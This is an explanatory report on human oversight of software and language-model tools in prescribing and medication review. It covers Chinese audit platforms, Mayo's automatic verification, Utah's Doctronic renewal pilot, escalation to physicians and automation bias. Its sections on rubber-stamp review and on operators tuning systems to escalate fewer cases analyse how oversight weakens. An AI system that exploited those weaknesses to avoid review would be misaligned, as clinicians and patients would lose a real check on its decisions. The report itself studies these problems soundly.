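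When a doctor enters an order, the platform gathers the patient's history, allergies and medicines from across the network, so it can detect when two clinics have prescribed the same drug. It then checks the order using fixed rules and a language model that draws on official guidelines and China's national formulary, and rates it red, yellow or green. A red rating blocks the order until the doctor corrects it or supplies strong clinical evidence. Doctors have more discretion when the risk is lower. Complex cases go to pharmacists at a remote review centre, who advise the doctor and make the final decision.

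The Shanghai children's hospital uses the same colours and defines them more exactly:

| Colour | Typical problem | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The medicine needs caution in children | The doctor sees a reminder and the order passes |
| Yellow | The dose is outside the usual range but within the safe limits, or there is a major interaction | The doctor gives a reason, and a pharmacist approves the order or rejects it with an explanation |
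| Red | The dose is harmful, or there is a life-threatening allergy | The system blocks the order until the doctor changes it |

Only yellow orders need a pharmacist there, and Wu and colleagues report that they have settled at about 3.7 per cent of prescriptions.

From November 2024 to October 2025, Sanya's platform checked 441,327 prescriptions and flagged 37,184 of them, or 8.4 per cent. Doctors modified 21,517, and pharmacists intercepted nearly 16,000, or about 43 a day across the whole network. A small team can manage that workload, and village clinics could hardly have hired enough pharmacists to do the same job on site.

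The platform's headline figure is a 99.30 per cent success rate for pharmacists' interventions. An intervention counts as successful if the doctor accepts the pharmacist's recommendation and the revised prescription passes a second review, so the rate measures how often doctors comply and doesn't show that the pharmacists were right. Sanya ties review results to doctors' performance evaluations and sends alerts about unusual prescribing to disciplinary officials, which gives doctors good reason to accept even mistaken objections.

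The two groups of corrections also add up to almost all the flagged prescriptions. If the groups don't overlap, the software raised hardly any false alarms, which would be remarkable. At the eye, ear, nose and throat hospital, pharmacists approved about 80 per cent of the flagged prescriptions they answered, although doctors there had already given a reason for each one.

The share of prescriptions flagged in Sanya fell from 11.92 per cent in the first month to 7.35 per cent in the last. Doctors may have learned to prescribe more safely, or just learned which prescriptions the software wouldn't flag. The first and last months also had only about 11,000 prescriptions each, while the ten months between them averaged nearly 42,000, so a different mix of clinics or patients could explain part of the fall.

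The study looked back at the platform's own records and had no control group. Its outcomes were flags, corrections and costs, so it can't show whether fewer patients came to harm. Inpatient drug costs fell by 23.5 per cent, but that compares 2023 with 2024, and the platform's recorded year of operation began only in November 2024. The paper notes that national purchasing and insurance reforms were also lowering costs at the time. It gives the number of rules as 12 million in one place and 900,000 in another.

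The results don't cover errors among the roughly 404,000 prescriptions that the software passed. The engine agreed with independent pharmacists in more than 90 per cent of 200 test cases, but that figure doesn't separate missed dangers from false alarms. A Chinese centre that prepares intravenous medicines rechecked prescriptions its software had approved. According to *The impact of pharmacist oriented mode on risk control*, pharmacists judged 400 of 39,810 to be improper under a new pharmacist-led routine, compared with 94 of 39,798 in a control group. The number of errors found therefore depended heavily on how the pharmacists worked.

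Some hospitals routinely do this kind of recheck. *Evaluation of the implementation effect of pre-audit of inpatient medical orders* describes a hospital where software screens each order, a reviewing pharmacist separates real problems from false alarms, and the dispensing pharmacist then checks all orders, including those the software passed. This is safer than Sanya's arrangement but saves pharmacists much less time.

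### Automatic verification in hospitals

American hospitals call it automatic verification when software releases a medication order without a pharmacist's review. *Design and evaluation of an electronic prospective medication order review system*, by Ojha, Anderson and colleagues, describes the most detailed test. They ran such software alongside pharmacists at the Mayo Clinic for several days in April 2022. The pharmacists couldn't see the software's decisions, so it couldn't influence them.

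The team chose ten frequently ordered medicines, including paracetamol, laxatives and anti-sickness drugs. It added some riskier ones, such as potassium chloride, to test the system's limits. An order was eligible only if the patient was an adult, and it then had to pass rules on:

- dose, form, route and frequency
- allergies, interactions and other contraindications
- duplicate treatment
- laboratory results and other relevant measurements

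Failing any rule would send the order to a pharmacist.

| | Software would release | Software would hold | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist accepted the order | 7,388 | 5,745 | 13,133 |
| Order changed or stopped at review | 105 | 166 | 271 |
| Total | 7,493 | 5,911 | 13,404 |

The software would have released 56 per cent of the orders. Pharmacists had changed or stopped 1.4 per cent of those at review, compared with 2.8 per cent of the orders it would have held and 2.0 per cent of all orders. The rules separated safer orders from riskier ones, but only modestly.

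Most of the 105 disagreements were minor. In 51 cases the pharmacist changed the timing, such as moving a stomach medicine to before meals. In 19, both the software and the pharmacist flagged a duplicate order but kept different copies. Six were reductions in a paracetamol dose, and five involved a heart-rhythm measurement. Ojha and colleagues reviewed the patients' charts and found no significant safety concern in any of the 105.

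But the pharmacists are a weak standard of comparison. They spent a median of 10 seconds on each order, and four seconds or less on a quarter of the orders. If the software and a hurried pharmacist both missed a problem, the study would have counted the order as correctly released.

Release rates varied sensibly between medicines. The software would have released 83 per cent of the orders pharmacists accepted for naloxone, which reverses opioid overdoses, but only 29 per cent of those for potassium chloride, which can stop the heart if the dose is wrong. The team estimated that automatic release would save pharmacists almost 29 hours a week, not counting the time spent keeping the rules up to date.

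Mayo ran a simulation because accreditation rules limit real use. The Joint Commission accredits many American hospitals, and its *Medication Dispensing* rejects any blanket policy of automatically verifying selected medicines. Besides the exception for urgent cases, it allows another when a licensed practitioner controls the ordering, preparation and administration of the medicine, as may happen in an emergency department.

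Automatic verification has spread nonetheless. Becker's Hospital Review's *A ‘catch-22’ in hospital drug autoverification* reports that the share of American hospitals using it rose from 51.6 per cent in 2016 to 73.4 per cent in 2023. Those figures include hospitals that use it only in the emergency department. Even there, many orders can skip pharmacist review. AHRQ PSNet's *Retrospective review for medication dose errors in pediatric emergency department medication orders* (2020) describes a children's emergency department where about 32,000 of 46,000 orders in a year bypassed pharmacists through automatic verification.

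*Auto verification resulting in medication errors in the emergency department* (2025) notes that few studies have examined the safety of auto-verification. A working group of the American Society of Health-System Pharmacists called this a "catch-22", because regulators want evidence before they allow wider use, but hospitals can't gather that evidence without wider use. Silent testing like Mayo's is a partial solution. It can reveal unsafe releases before they reach patients, provided that the results are compared with the decisions of careful reviewers who have more than 10 seconds per order.

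The best argument for releasing routine orders without review is that pharmacists may then review the rest more accurately. Pharmacy Times' *What makes pharmacist mistakes more likely* describes a study of about 1.9 million orders at a medical centre in Houston, which found that pharmacists made more mistakes when they had more orders to verify. The study included only 92 known errors and could not count mistakes that nobody noticed.

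### Pharmacists working with language models

Mayo's rules could check only information held in separate fields of the record, whereas a language model can also read a doctor's notes. Ong, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety*, tested whether such a model could help pharmacists find prescribing errors in 16 clinical specialties.

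Six pharmacists from two hospitals reviewed one set of cases unaided and a different set with the model's comments, in random order and at least a day apart. The researchers also scored the model on its own. A panel of experienced pharmacists and physicians had identified the errors in advance. A correct answer had to identify the problem, propose an acceptable remedy and create no new risk for the patient.

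| | Pharmacist alone | Model alone | Pharmacist with model |
|---|---|---|---|
| All errors found | 46% | 51% | 61% |
| Errors that could cause serious harm found | About 44% | 52% | 66% |

Pharmacist and model together did best, but with so few pharmacists the differences in overall accuracy could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.38). They still missed a third of the serious errors. The share of reported problems that were genuine rose slightly, from 52 to 57 per cent, so the extra detections did not come from raising more false alarms.

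Pharmacists found fewer dosing errors with the model, however: 43 per cent, compared with 52 per cent alone. Ong and colleagues suggest that the model's general training didn't match local dosing practice, and they cite a study in which wrong AI predictions made radiologists less accurate. Automation bias is one possible cause. Leaving doses to fixed rules that use the patient's test results would be safer, and the Shanghai children's hospital already does this. For example, its system blocked an ordinary dose of cetirizine for a five-year-old with severe kidney impairment and recommended half the amount, once a day instead of twice.

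The cases were fictional, with errors adapted from real hospital reports. The 40 patients had 91 errors and a median of 13 medication orders each. A pharmacist who finds an error in almost every case will keep looking, but in a queue of routine renewals most have no errors. Participants had about 12 minutes per case, or nearly a minute per order, compared with Mayo's median of 10 seconds.

The model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and giving it the hospital's own drug guidelines did not improve its accuracy, which went from 51 to 49 per cent. That model is now well out of date, and a current one would almost certainly find more errors by itself. We still wouldn't know how well pharmacists catch the mistakes a current model makes, which may be harder to spot if they are rarer and more plausible.

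Narrower tasks are easier to supervise. *Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies*, a study from Amazon, concerns the step where technicians turn a prescriber's shorthand into instructions a patient can follow. A pharmacist can compare these instructions with the original prescription in seconds, whereas checking a model's review of 13 medicines means redoing most of it.

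### The dispute over pharmacists' authority

Most American states let pharmacists provide emergency refills when they can't reach the prescriber. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, only Arizona and Oklahoma restrict them to declared emergencies. Utah then gave software a broader power to renew prescriptions, which many pharmacists resent.

| | Pharmacist's emergency refill in Utah | Doctronic renewal |
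|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To cover an emergency | Routine renewal |
| Medicines | Any non-controlled medicine in current use and on file at the pharmacy | The 192 on the formulary |
| Supply | 30 days or the quantity last dispensed | 30, 60 or 90 days |
| Information | Pharmacy records, conversation and any measurements taken | A national dispensing record, a photograph of the label and the patient's typed answers |

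Pharmacists can supply a wider range of medicines than the software, but only as a stopgap. The software can handle ordinary renewals, which pharmacists still have to request from a clinic.

Nau argues that pharmacists should have "at least as much authority" as a system that knows less about the patient. In Healthesystems' *Expert Q&A* (2026), Sandy Shtab, an executive at the pharmacy benefits company, says that pharmacists have sought similar powers for years, within physician-led arrangements, and that lawmakers have not granted them. Shtab describes the pilot as technology leapfrogging a qualified profession. A colleague, the pharmacist Silvia Sacalis, compares the pilot to a collaborative practice agreement, in which a physician allows a pharmacist to make certain decisions within set limits, though in Utah software makes them.

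Utah already lets pharmacists supply a medicine from a dispensing record. The Office cites this precedent, as it did against requiring health records, to argue that Doctronic shouldn't have to meet a higher standard. It also argues that software could renew medicine in minutes for patients who now wait weeks or months for a new doctor's appointment.

This works better as a defense of the pilot than as a reply to the pharmacists. If a dispensing record is enough for software, it should be enough for a pharmacist who has the same record and can also take the patient's blood pressure. Better access doesn't justify treating the two differently either, since most patients have to collect the medicine from a pharmacy anyway. However, a chatbot is available at night, and a patient in a remote area may prefer one trip to two.

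There are still reasons to treat them differently. The pilot is temporary, while a change in pharmacists' powers would probably be permanent and cover the whole state. Pharmacies also earn money by dispensing, so they have an incentive to approve renewals. Doctronic has commercial interests too, but its patients pay their $4 fee before the software assesses them. Nau notes that Utah has been writing new rules on pharmacist prescribing, so the gap may narrow.

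For now, pharmacists in the pilot receive renewals labelled as AI-generated and can escalate any of them to a Doctronic physician, but the pilot gives them no power to grant a renewal the software has declined. Nau also worries that the patient's regular doctor may never learn of the renewal. A state could address both problems by letting the software interview the patient and prepare the renewal. A pharmacist with delegated authority would then take any necessary measurements, make the decision and notify the doctor.

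## Escalating a case to a physician

Ruth, who mentioned new bruises while renewing her apixaban, needs a physician. Someone has to look at the bruises, order blood tests and perhaps change her dose, and most pharmacists can't do all of that on their own authority. The software can't either, but it can send the physician the information it has in a form that lets them act quickly.

### What the handover contains

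A handover has to answer six questions. For Ruth it might look like this:

| Question | Ruth's handover |
|---|---|
| What triggered it? | New bruises on both arms over two weeks, described in her own words |
| What did the software gather? | Age 74; apixaban 5 mg twice a day; 30 days' supply dispensed 26 days ago; she says she has had no falls, black stools or new medicines |
| What is missing? | Weight, kidney function and platelet count |
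| How urgent is it? | Same day |
| Who answers, and by when? | The duty physician by 5 pm, then a named backup |
| What happens to her supply? | She has four days of tablets left and keeps taking them unless a clinician tells her to stop |

The summary, like the pharmacist's screen, should list missing results as missing. It should also separate what Ruth denied from what nobody asked her about, since a physician who reads "no black stools" will assume she answered the question.

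Every case has two deadlines, one based on the medical danger and the other on when the patient's tablets run out, and the physician has to meet the earlier one. A man who needs a more recent blood test before renewing his blood-pressure medicine may be able to wait a week medically, but if he has two tablets left, he needs an answer tomorrow or a short interim supply. An automatic interim supply is less suitable for Ruth because her medicine may be causing the bruises, so a physician should approve any extra tablets for her.

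Some services set much tighter limits than the 24 business hours reported for urgent cases in Legion's pilot. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett et al., 2025) describes Mo, a chatbot from the telehealth company Alan. A general practitioner must rate each of Mo's replies within 15 minutes, and can edit a reply or take over the conversation. The paper also describes ASHABot, which answers questions from community health workers in India and passes the ones it can't answer to nurse-midwives, who vote on a reply. Voting may work for general questions, but Ruth's case should have one named physician, because people sharing a queue can each assume that someone else is handling it.

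### What prescribers want to see

*The Clinician's Veto*, published in June 2026, asked 136 American prescribers what software should show them when it escalates a case because it is unsure. Three-quarters were physicians, and most of the rest were nurse practitioners.

The survey distinguished two reasons for being unsure. Aleatoric uncertainty is inherent in the case: several medicines would be reasonable, and the evidence doesn't clearly favour one. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the software's lack of knowledge, for example because its training data contained few patients like this one. More training data could reduce the second kind but not the first. About 60 per cent of respondents said the two situations called for fundamentally different approaches, and their choice of display changed accordingly:

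| Preferred display | Evidence doesn't favour one medicine | Patient is unlike those in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Competing options, with the software's confidence in each | 71.0% | 36.9% |
| The patient's clinical data only | 15.3% | 46.9% |
| Any other answer, including a single recommendation | 13.7% | 16.2% |

*The Clinician's Veto* argues that software should give no recommendation when it lacks knowledge, since a physician might follow a suggestion with no sound basis. Its respondents tended to favor this option, but fewer than half chose it. Ruth's problem fits neither scenario. The software may have data on thousands of patients like her but not her platelet count, so the most useful thing it can show is which test to order.

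Few respondents wanted software to prescribe without a clinician's sign-off. For refills of low-risk medicines, 23.5 per cent supported it for patients without complex conditions and 14 per cent for patients with them. Support was 5 per cent or less for refills of high-risk medicines and for all new prescriptions.

About two-thirds also said they would not permit AI prescribing without calibrated escalation, in which the software stops and calls a clinician whenever a reliable measure of its confidence falls too low. This group may include people who oppose AI prescribing even with such a mechanism, because the question had no answer for them and they would probably have picked the strictest one available. Respondents also rated escalation based on unreliable confidence scores as less safe than no escalation, at 2.06 on a five-point scale where 3 meant "about the same", compared with 3.71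 for escalation based on reliable scores.

The survey then described four cases in which a patient had a serious reaction to a medicine the software had newly prescribed. In two, the software did not disclose its confidence or escalate the case. In the other two, it did both, and the clinician agreed with it and recorded why. Respondents rated the responsibility of each of five parties from 0 to 5.

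On average, respondents held organisations (the AI company, the regulator and the health system) more responsible than individuals (the clinician and the patient) in all four cases. The average for individuals understates how much they blamed the clinician, because it includes the patient, whom they consistently held least responsible. When the software hadn't escalated the case, respondents blamed the AI company 0.29 points more if the software had been confident than if it had been unsure. When a clinician had approved the prescription, they blamed the clinician 0.16 points less if the software had been confident.

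*The Clinician's Veto* concludes that clinicians accept more responsibility when they can see the software's confidence level. That may be true, but in those cases the clinician had also approved the prescription, which is reason enough to feel responsible for it. The difference was also small, at 0.16 on this scale.

A survey of stated preferences can't show which display leads to better decisions. Respondents didn't review any cases, so someone who prefers to see competing options might still pick the first on the list when many patients are waiting. The questions also stated why the software was unsure, but real software has to work out the reason and may get it wrong. Most respondents came from one university-linked hospital system, and the researchers acknowledge that they didn't test how people would feel about liability if they had too little time to learn about the patient.

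### Google's study of delayed advice

Vedadi and colleagues did test what physicians decide, using a version of Google's AMIE that withholds individual advice until a physician approves it. The system, g-AMIE, works in three steps:

1. It interviews the patient by text without offering a diagnosis or treatment. A second AI agent checks each message before it goes out and rewrites any that contain individual advice.
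2. It writes a note covering what the patient reported, any measurements, its assessment and a plan, and drafts a message to the patient.
3. A physician reads the note next to the full transcript, edits it, and either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

This is called asynchronous oversight because the physician doesn't have to be present during the interview and can review the case later.

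In the study, actors played patients in 60 scenarios. Each actor performed the same scenario for g-AMIE, for one of 20 early-career primary care physicians, and for one of a group of 20 nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The clinicians followed the same rule against giving advice. Twenty physicians with more experience then reviewed the notes without knowing who or what had written them, and other physicians judged the results.

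| Result | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews free of individual advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Correct diagnosis ranked first, as graded by AI | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Message accepted, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Overall quality after review rated favourably | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |

These figures don't show that g-AMIE is better than the clinicians it was compared with. Physicians normally discuss possible diagnoses during a consultation, and those in the study were not trained to avoid doing so. Alphabet, Google's parent company, also funded the work.

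The overseeing physicians accepted 93.3 per cent of g-AMIE's messages, but the independent judges considered the physicians' decision appropriate in only half of g-AMIE's cases. The judges attributed this to poor editing more often than to a lack of information, which they found in only 6.7 per cent of cases. Edits improved g-AMIE's diagnoses in about 4 of the 60 scenarios and made them worse in 13, although they tended to improve its follow-up plans.

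This could partly be a statistical effect, because there is more room to spoil a good draft than to improve it. The judges may also have disagreed with the reviewers about what a good note looks like. And the reviewers couldn't question the patient themselves, as a real physician could. In interviews, they said the set-up gave them too few ways to contact the patient or escalate the case. For Ruth, the most important feature may be a way to start a phone call.

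Physicians spent about 40 per cent less time reviewing a g-AMIE case than physicians in an earlier study spent on a full text consultation. They saved time because they didn't have to interview the patient. Physicians who approve routine renewals from a queue often don't interview patients anyway, so they may not see the same saving.

*Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026) supports this doubt. Three physicians reviewed AI-drafted reports on 24 patients and changed only about 8 per cent of the content, but on average they reported saving no time compared with writing the reports themselves, because they were accountable for the content and still had to verify all of it.

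### Studies with real patients

In Google's next study, *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 patients of a Boston clinic chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment. A physician watched each conversation live and could stop it if the patient seemed at risk, became very distressed or asked to end it.

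Supervisors never had to stop a conversation. They stepped in with a comment three times, once because AMIE treated a past operation as upcoming. *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (Live Well News, 2026) reports that supervisors corrected or added to up to six chats. A sample of 100 patients is too small to rule out a rare but serious failure.

Patients in the study saw their own clinicians as planned, and neither the patients nor the clinicians saw AMIE's treatment plans, so the study didn't test delayed approval. Other physicians compared AMIE's plans with the clinicians' without knowing which was which. They found no significant difference in safety or appropriateness, but rated AMIE's plans as less practical and less cost-effective.

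Any handover could also go unread. In the study, clinicians were supposed to receive AMIE's transcript and summary before the visit, but in 16 of the 60 surveys they returned, they said they hadn't had a chance to read either. In a face-to-face visit, the clinician can ask the patient again, but a physician who approves a prescription remotely without reading the handover has no other information to base the decision on.

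*The Clinician's Veto* identifies only one published prospective trial of autonomous AI prescribing, by Chen and colleagues in 2025. Their algorithm used laboratory data to prescribe an immunosuppressant to transplant patients, and physicians could veto its decisions. This task is much narrower than responding to whatever a patient brings up.

In August 2026, Google Research's *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* reported that a larger, nationwide randomised study of conversational AI was under way with the virtual care company Included Health. Included Health (2026) has announced a published case study of its own assistant, which answers routine health questions and can pass patients to clinicians. The best evidence on delayed approval of a chatbot's advice still comes from consultations with actors playing patients.

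### A recommendation, reasons or a list of options

A bare recommendation, such as "do not renew", is the quickest to read but gives the physician nothing to check. In the survey, at most about one prescriber in six wanted a single recommendation of any kind when the software's answer was uncertain.

Adding reasons lets the physician look for a mistake, but a convincing explanation can also hide one. In one case, g-AMIE's note left out the patient's upper right abdominal pain, then treated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely because that symptom was missing. The argument would have looked sound to anyone who read only the note. Reasons also take time to read. The overseeing physicians often deleted g-AMIE's justification for its diagnosis, and its longer notes took slightly longer to review than the clinicians' notes. *The Clinician's Veto* didn't include a recommendation with reasons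 among its answer choices, so its results don't show whether prescribers would prefer one to a list of options.

A list of options makes the physician choose. Ruth's list might include keeping her dose while she waits for blood tests, lowering it, switching to another medicine, or examining her today. The evidence for this format is the 71 per cent who preferred it when the choice was finely balanced. But the physician may not think of an option the software has left out.

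Another approach is to withhold the software's opinion until the physician has written a plan. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026), nine primary care physicians covered 200 written scenarios between them, writing their own plan for each patient before seeing the AI's recommendation and deciding whether to revise. In a clinic, this order would take longer, but it would leave a record of what the physician thought before the software could influence them.

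For a case like Ruth's, it seems sensible to show the physician the facts and the gaps first, then reveal the options after the physician records a provisional decision. Routine escalations probably don't justify the extra minutes. A randomised comparison could settle this fairly cheaply by giving physicians the same cases in different formats, with errors planted in some.

### How escalation fails

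The physician may see only what the software passes on. Including the transcript, as Google's study did, lets the physician find errors in the summary but doesn't reveal facts that never came up in the interview. A second reviewer may not help. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that when a physician asked for more information before approving a renewal, a second physician reviewed the request and in most cases disagreed with it. The second physician may often have been right, but when a physician asks for a missing test, the renewal should wait until someone gets the result or explains why the test isn't needed.

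Pricing can distort how both patients and operators behave. Suppose a service charged $4 for a renewal, as Doctronic does, and $50 for the physician visit that followed an escalation. Ruth might give up, or start again and leave out the bruises. An operator that sells such visits also profits from unneeded escalations. If the price includes the physician's answer, the operator instead has a reason to escalate too few cases, because five minutes of a physician's time at $150 an hour costs $12.50, about three times the fee. Spreading that cost over all patients would be affordable. If one request in five needed a physician, it would add $2.50 to each renewal, and no patient would pay extra for reporting symptoms that led to an escalation.

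Slow answers are often the result of a queue running close to its limit. Suppose one physician can handle an average of 12 cases an hour, and that cases arrive at random and vary in length. In the simplest queueing model, the average time from escalation to answer is

**1 ÷ (cases the physician can handle per hour − cases arriving per hour)**

When 9 cases arrive an hour, patients wait an average of 20 minutes for an answer. The average wait rises to an hour at 11 cases and two hours at 11.5. A second physician would cut the two-hour wait to less than seven minutes, but the operator would have to pay another salary. Escalating 22 per cent fewer cases would cut it to 20 minutes at no extra cost.

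That makes it tempting to have the software escalate fewer cases, and there will usually be evidence for doing so. After physicians who reviewed Doctronic's escalations called some of them overly cautious, its co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. Removing unneeded escalations is reasonable and fairly safe while physicians review every case. Once they check only a sample of the released renewals, they will still see every unneeded escalation but very few of the cases that the software should have escalated and didn't, so nearly all the feedback will favour escalating less.

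An operator should therefore have to show that a looser threshold still catches a fixed set of dangerous cases, and someone else should approve the change. Only 5.3 per cent of the prescribers in *The Clinician's Veto* thought the AI company should be mainly responsible for setting the threshold. Doctronic's agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires monthly counts of accepted and denied renewals, with physicians' agreement rates for each. It doesn't require figures on how long escalated patients waited, how many gave up or how many ran out of medicine while waiting, although the Office can ask for more data.

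## Whether clinicians who sign off still exercise judgement

The pharmacist and physician tiers both rely on a clinician who will sometimes reject the software's advice. But approving the advice usually takes one click, which leaves the same record whether the clinician studied the patient's case or only glanced at it.

### Four tests of a meaningful review

A review protects patients only if it passes four tests:

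- The reviewer can see the facts that would expose a mistake.
- The reviewer has time to read those facts and think about them.
- The reviewer can refuse, the refusal holds, and refusing isn't much more trouble than approving.
- The reviewer catches a good share of the software's errors, and someone measures that share.

An inspector can check the screen to see what information clinicians have, the rota to see how much time they have, and the rules to see whether they can refuse. The eye, ear, nose and throat hospital in Shanghai would fail on time because of its 30-second limit, and on the power to refuse because its pharmacists are easily overruled.

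Whether clinicians catch errors is harder to check. Suppose a pharmacist reviews 200 cases a day and the software is wrong in six of them (3 per cent). Suppose also, as in the table, that the pharmacist never rejects good advice.

| Reviewer | Errors caught a day | Errors missed a day | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches every error | 6 | 0 | 97.0% |
| Catches 70% | 4.2 | 1.8 | 97.9% |
| Catches 30% | 1.8 | 4.2 | 99.1% |
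| Approves everything | 0 | 6 | 100% |

Clinicians agree with the AI more often when they review its advice less carefully, so a reported agreement rate of 99 per cent, in Utah or anywhere else, could reflect either excellent software or an inattentive reviewer.

The main reason to expect inattention is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking. It can lead a pharmacist to approve a bad suggestion, or to overlook a danger because the software didn't flag it. An overlooked danger is harder to detect afterwards because the record contains no warning about it.

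### What hospitals learned from medication alerts

Long before chatbots existed, hospitals had software that warned doctors about dangerous prescriptions, and doctors dismissed most of the warnings. In *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025) reviewed 44 studies and estimated that clinicians override 79.8 per cent of drug interaction alerts. Rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4 to 95.7 per cent.

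Many alerts deserve to be dismissed, so overriding them is not necessarily negligent. According to *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients*, only one alert in eleven justified action before the patient's next regular visit. The rest were irrelevant or concerned problems that someone was already managing. A physician who responded perfectly to alerts like these would override about 91 per cent of them.

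The useful alerts still got lost among the others. When action was justified, the prescribing physician hadn't taken any, and the study couldn't establish why. O'Sullivan and colleagues found rates of inappropriate overrides from 3.2 per cent to more than 90 per cent, so a high override rate alone is weak evidence of how carefully clinicians read alerts. The reasons doctors enter are not much better evidence, because "will monitor", one of the most common, could be a real plan or just the quickest way past the screen.

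Grading alerts by severity seems to increase clinicians' compliance with them. *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared two academic medical centres that used the same interaction checker. Only one centre displayed alerts differently according to severity.

| | Graded alerts | Ungraded alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts studied | 31,876 | 39,474 |
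| All alerts accepted | 29% | 10% |
| Most severe alerts accepted | 100% | 34% |
| Moderately severe alerts accepted | 29% | 10% |

The 100 per cent figure is partly a product of the design, because the hospital with graded alerts used hard stops, which block the clinician's order, for the most severe ones. The figures for moderately severe alerts are more informative, since doctors at both hospitals could ignore them and usually did. But the hospitals may have differed in many ways besides their alerts, and the study measured how often doctors complied, regardless of whether the alert was right.

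Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tested a stricter approach in a randomised trial published in 2010. Warfarin, a blood thinner, is much more likely to cause bleeding when a patient also takes the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Their alert blocked an order for the pair unless the doctor certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both. Doctors dropped the order after 57.2 per cent of these alerts (111 of 194), compared with 13.5 per cent (20 of 148) under usual practice, which relied on a pharmacist to intervene.

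The university's ethics board stopped the trial after six months because four patients had waited too long for a medicine they needed, two for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. Penn Medicine, the university's health system, reports that none of them was harmed. The board had at first rejected the trial because it thought the block would so obviously work that denying it to half the patients would be unethical.

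Strom's alert changed what doctors did by making it hard for them to disagree, which is a poor way to preserve judgement. About 300 patients a year at the two hospitals receive both medicines, some with good reason, such as treatment for HIV. By the time the results came out, the hospitals had a gentler system in which a pharmacist calls when both are ordered. The middle tier could do the same, because a block is much safer when someone can quickly hear the doctor's reason.

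Better compliance doesn't guarantee healthier patients. Almost all of the 69 studies reviewed in *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* found better prescribing. In one of them, though, surgical infections rose after a hospital introduced an alert to shorten preventive antibiotics in heart surgery. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* found only eight eligible controlled studies of interaction alerts from 1990 to the end of 2024, and describes the effect on patients as unproven.

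### Pharmacists checking pills with AI

Alert studies rarely show what happens when the software is wrong. To test this, Lester, Rowell and colleagues (2025) at the University of Michigan deliberately gave pharmacists incorrect advice. In *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, 30 American pharmacists compared photographs of filled medicine vials with reference pictures of the correct pill. Each checked 100 vials alone and 100 with AI help.

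Half of the pharmacists saw only the AI's verdict, as ticks or crosses for the pill's imprint, colour, shape and score line. The other half also saw a chart of the AI's confidence. The AI normally identifies about 98 per cent of pills correctly, but the team chose images on which its advice would be right only 79 per cent of the time. The table gives the share of decisions that pharmacists got right.

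| | No AI help | AI verdict only | AI verdict and confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong pills, and the AI says reject | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Wrong pills, but the AI says accept | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| Right pills, and the AI says accept | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Right pills, but the AI says reject | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |

Good advice helped a great deal. Working alone, pharmacists missed almost one in five wrong fills, although they only had to match two pictures. Bad advice did the clearest damage in the bottom row, where it led pharmacists to reject many correct fills. These rejections waste time but rarely endanger a patient.

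The second row covers the dangerous mistake, accepting the wrong pills, but the evidence there is thin. Each pharmacist saw only two vials of wrong pills that the AI recommended accepting, so each percentage is based on 30 decisions. Pharmacists who saw the confidence chart got 25 right, and those who didn't got 23. A difference of two decisions can't establish Lester and colleagues' conclusion that showing confidence protects against bad advice to approve.

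Another weakness of the comparison with unaided pharmacists is that the two conditions used different vials. An AI tends to make mistakes on difficult images. In a later Michigan experiment with the same kind of AI, 93 per cent of its errors confused two medicines of the same colour and shape. People also find look-alike pills hard to tell apart, so the advice may not have caused some of the pharmacists' mistakes. Either way, a reviewer is likely to do worst on some of the same cases as the software.

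Automation bias can evidently affect people who are still checking. Tsai, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists*, tracked the same 30 pharmacists' eyes through their webcams. The pharmacists directed between 19 and 26 per cent of their glances at the AI's display, but they looked at the photograph of the filled vial as often as they did without help. When the advice was wrong, they spent longer looking at the original pictures.

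Accurate software can make a pharmacist safer even if the pharmacist trusts it too much. As a rough calculation, suppose 150 of 10,000 vials contain the wrong pills and the AI wrongly accepts 1.5 per cent of those. At the trial's detection rates, unaided pharmacists would miss about 28 wrong vials, pharmacists shown the AI's verdict about 13, and those also shown its confidence about 6. But these rates come from an experiment in which 24 of every 100 vials were wrong, and a pharmacist who sees one or two in 100 may be less alert.

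### Physicians given flawed advice

Comparing a pill with a reference picture shows whether it is the right one. Physicians usually have no such reference and have to work through the case again to find out whether the advice is sound. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial of this harder task, conducted in Pakistan from June to August 2025.

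NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a study of 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on using AI. They worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o) if they wished. One group received suggestions without errors, while the researchers inserted clinically significant errors into the other group's suggestions. About 70 per cent of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, and those exposed to flawed advice scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

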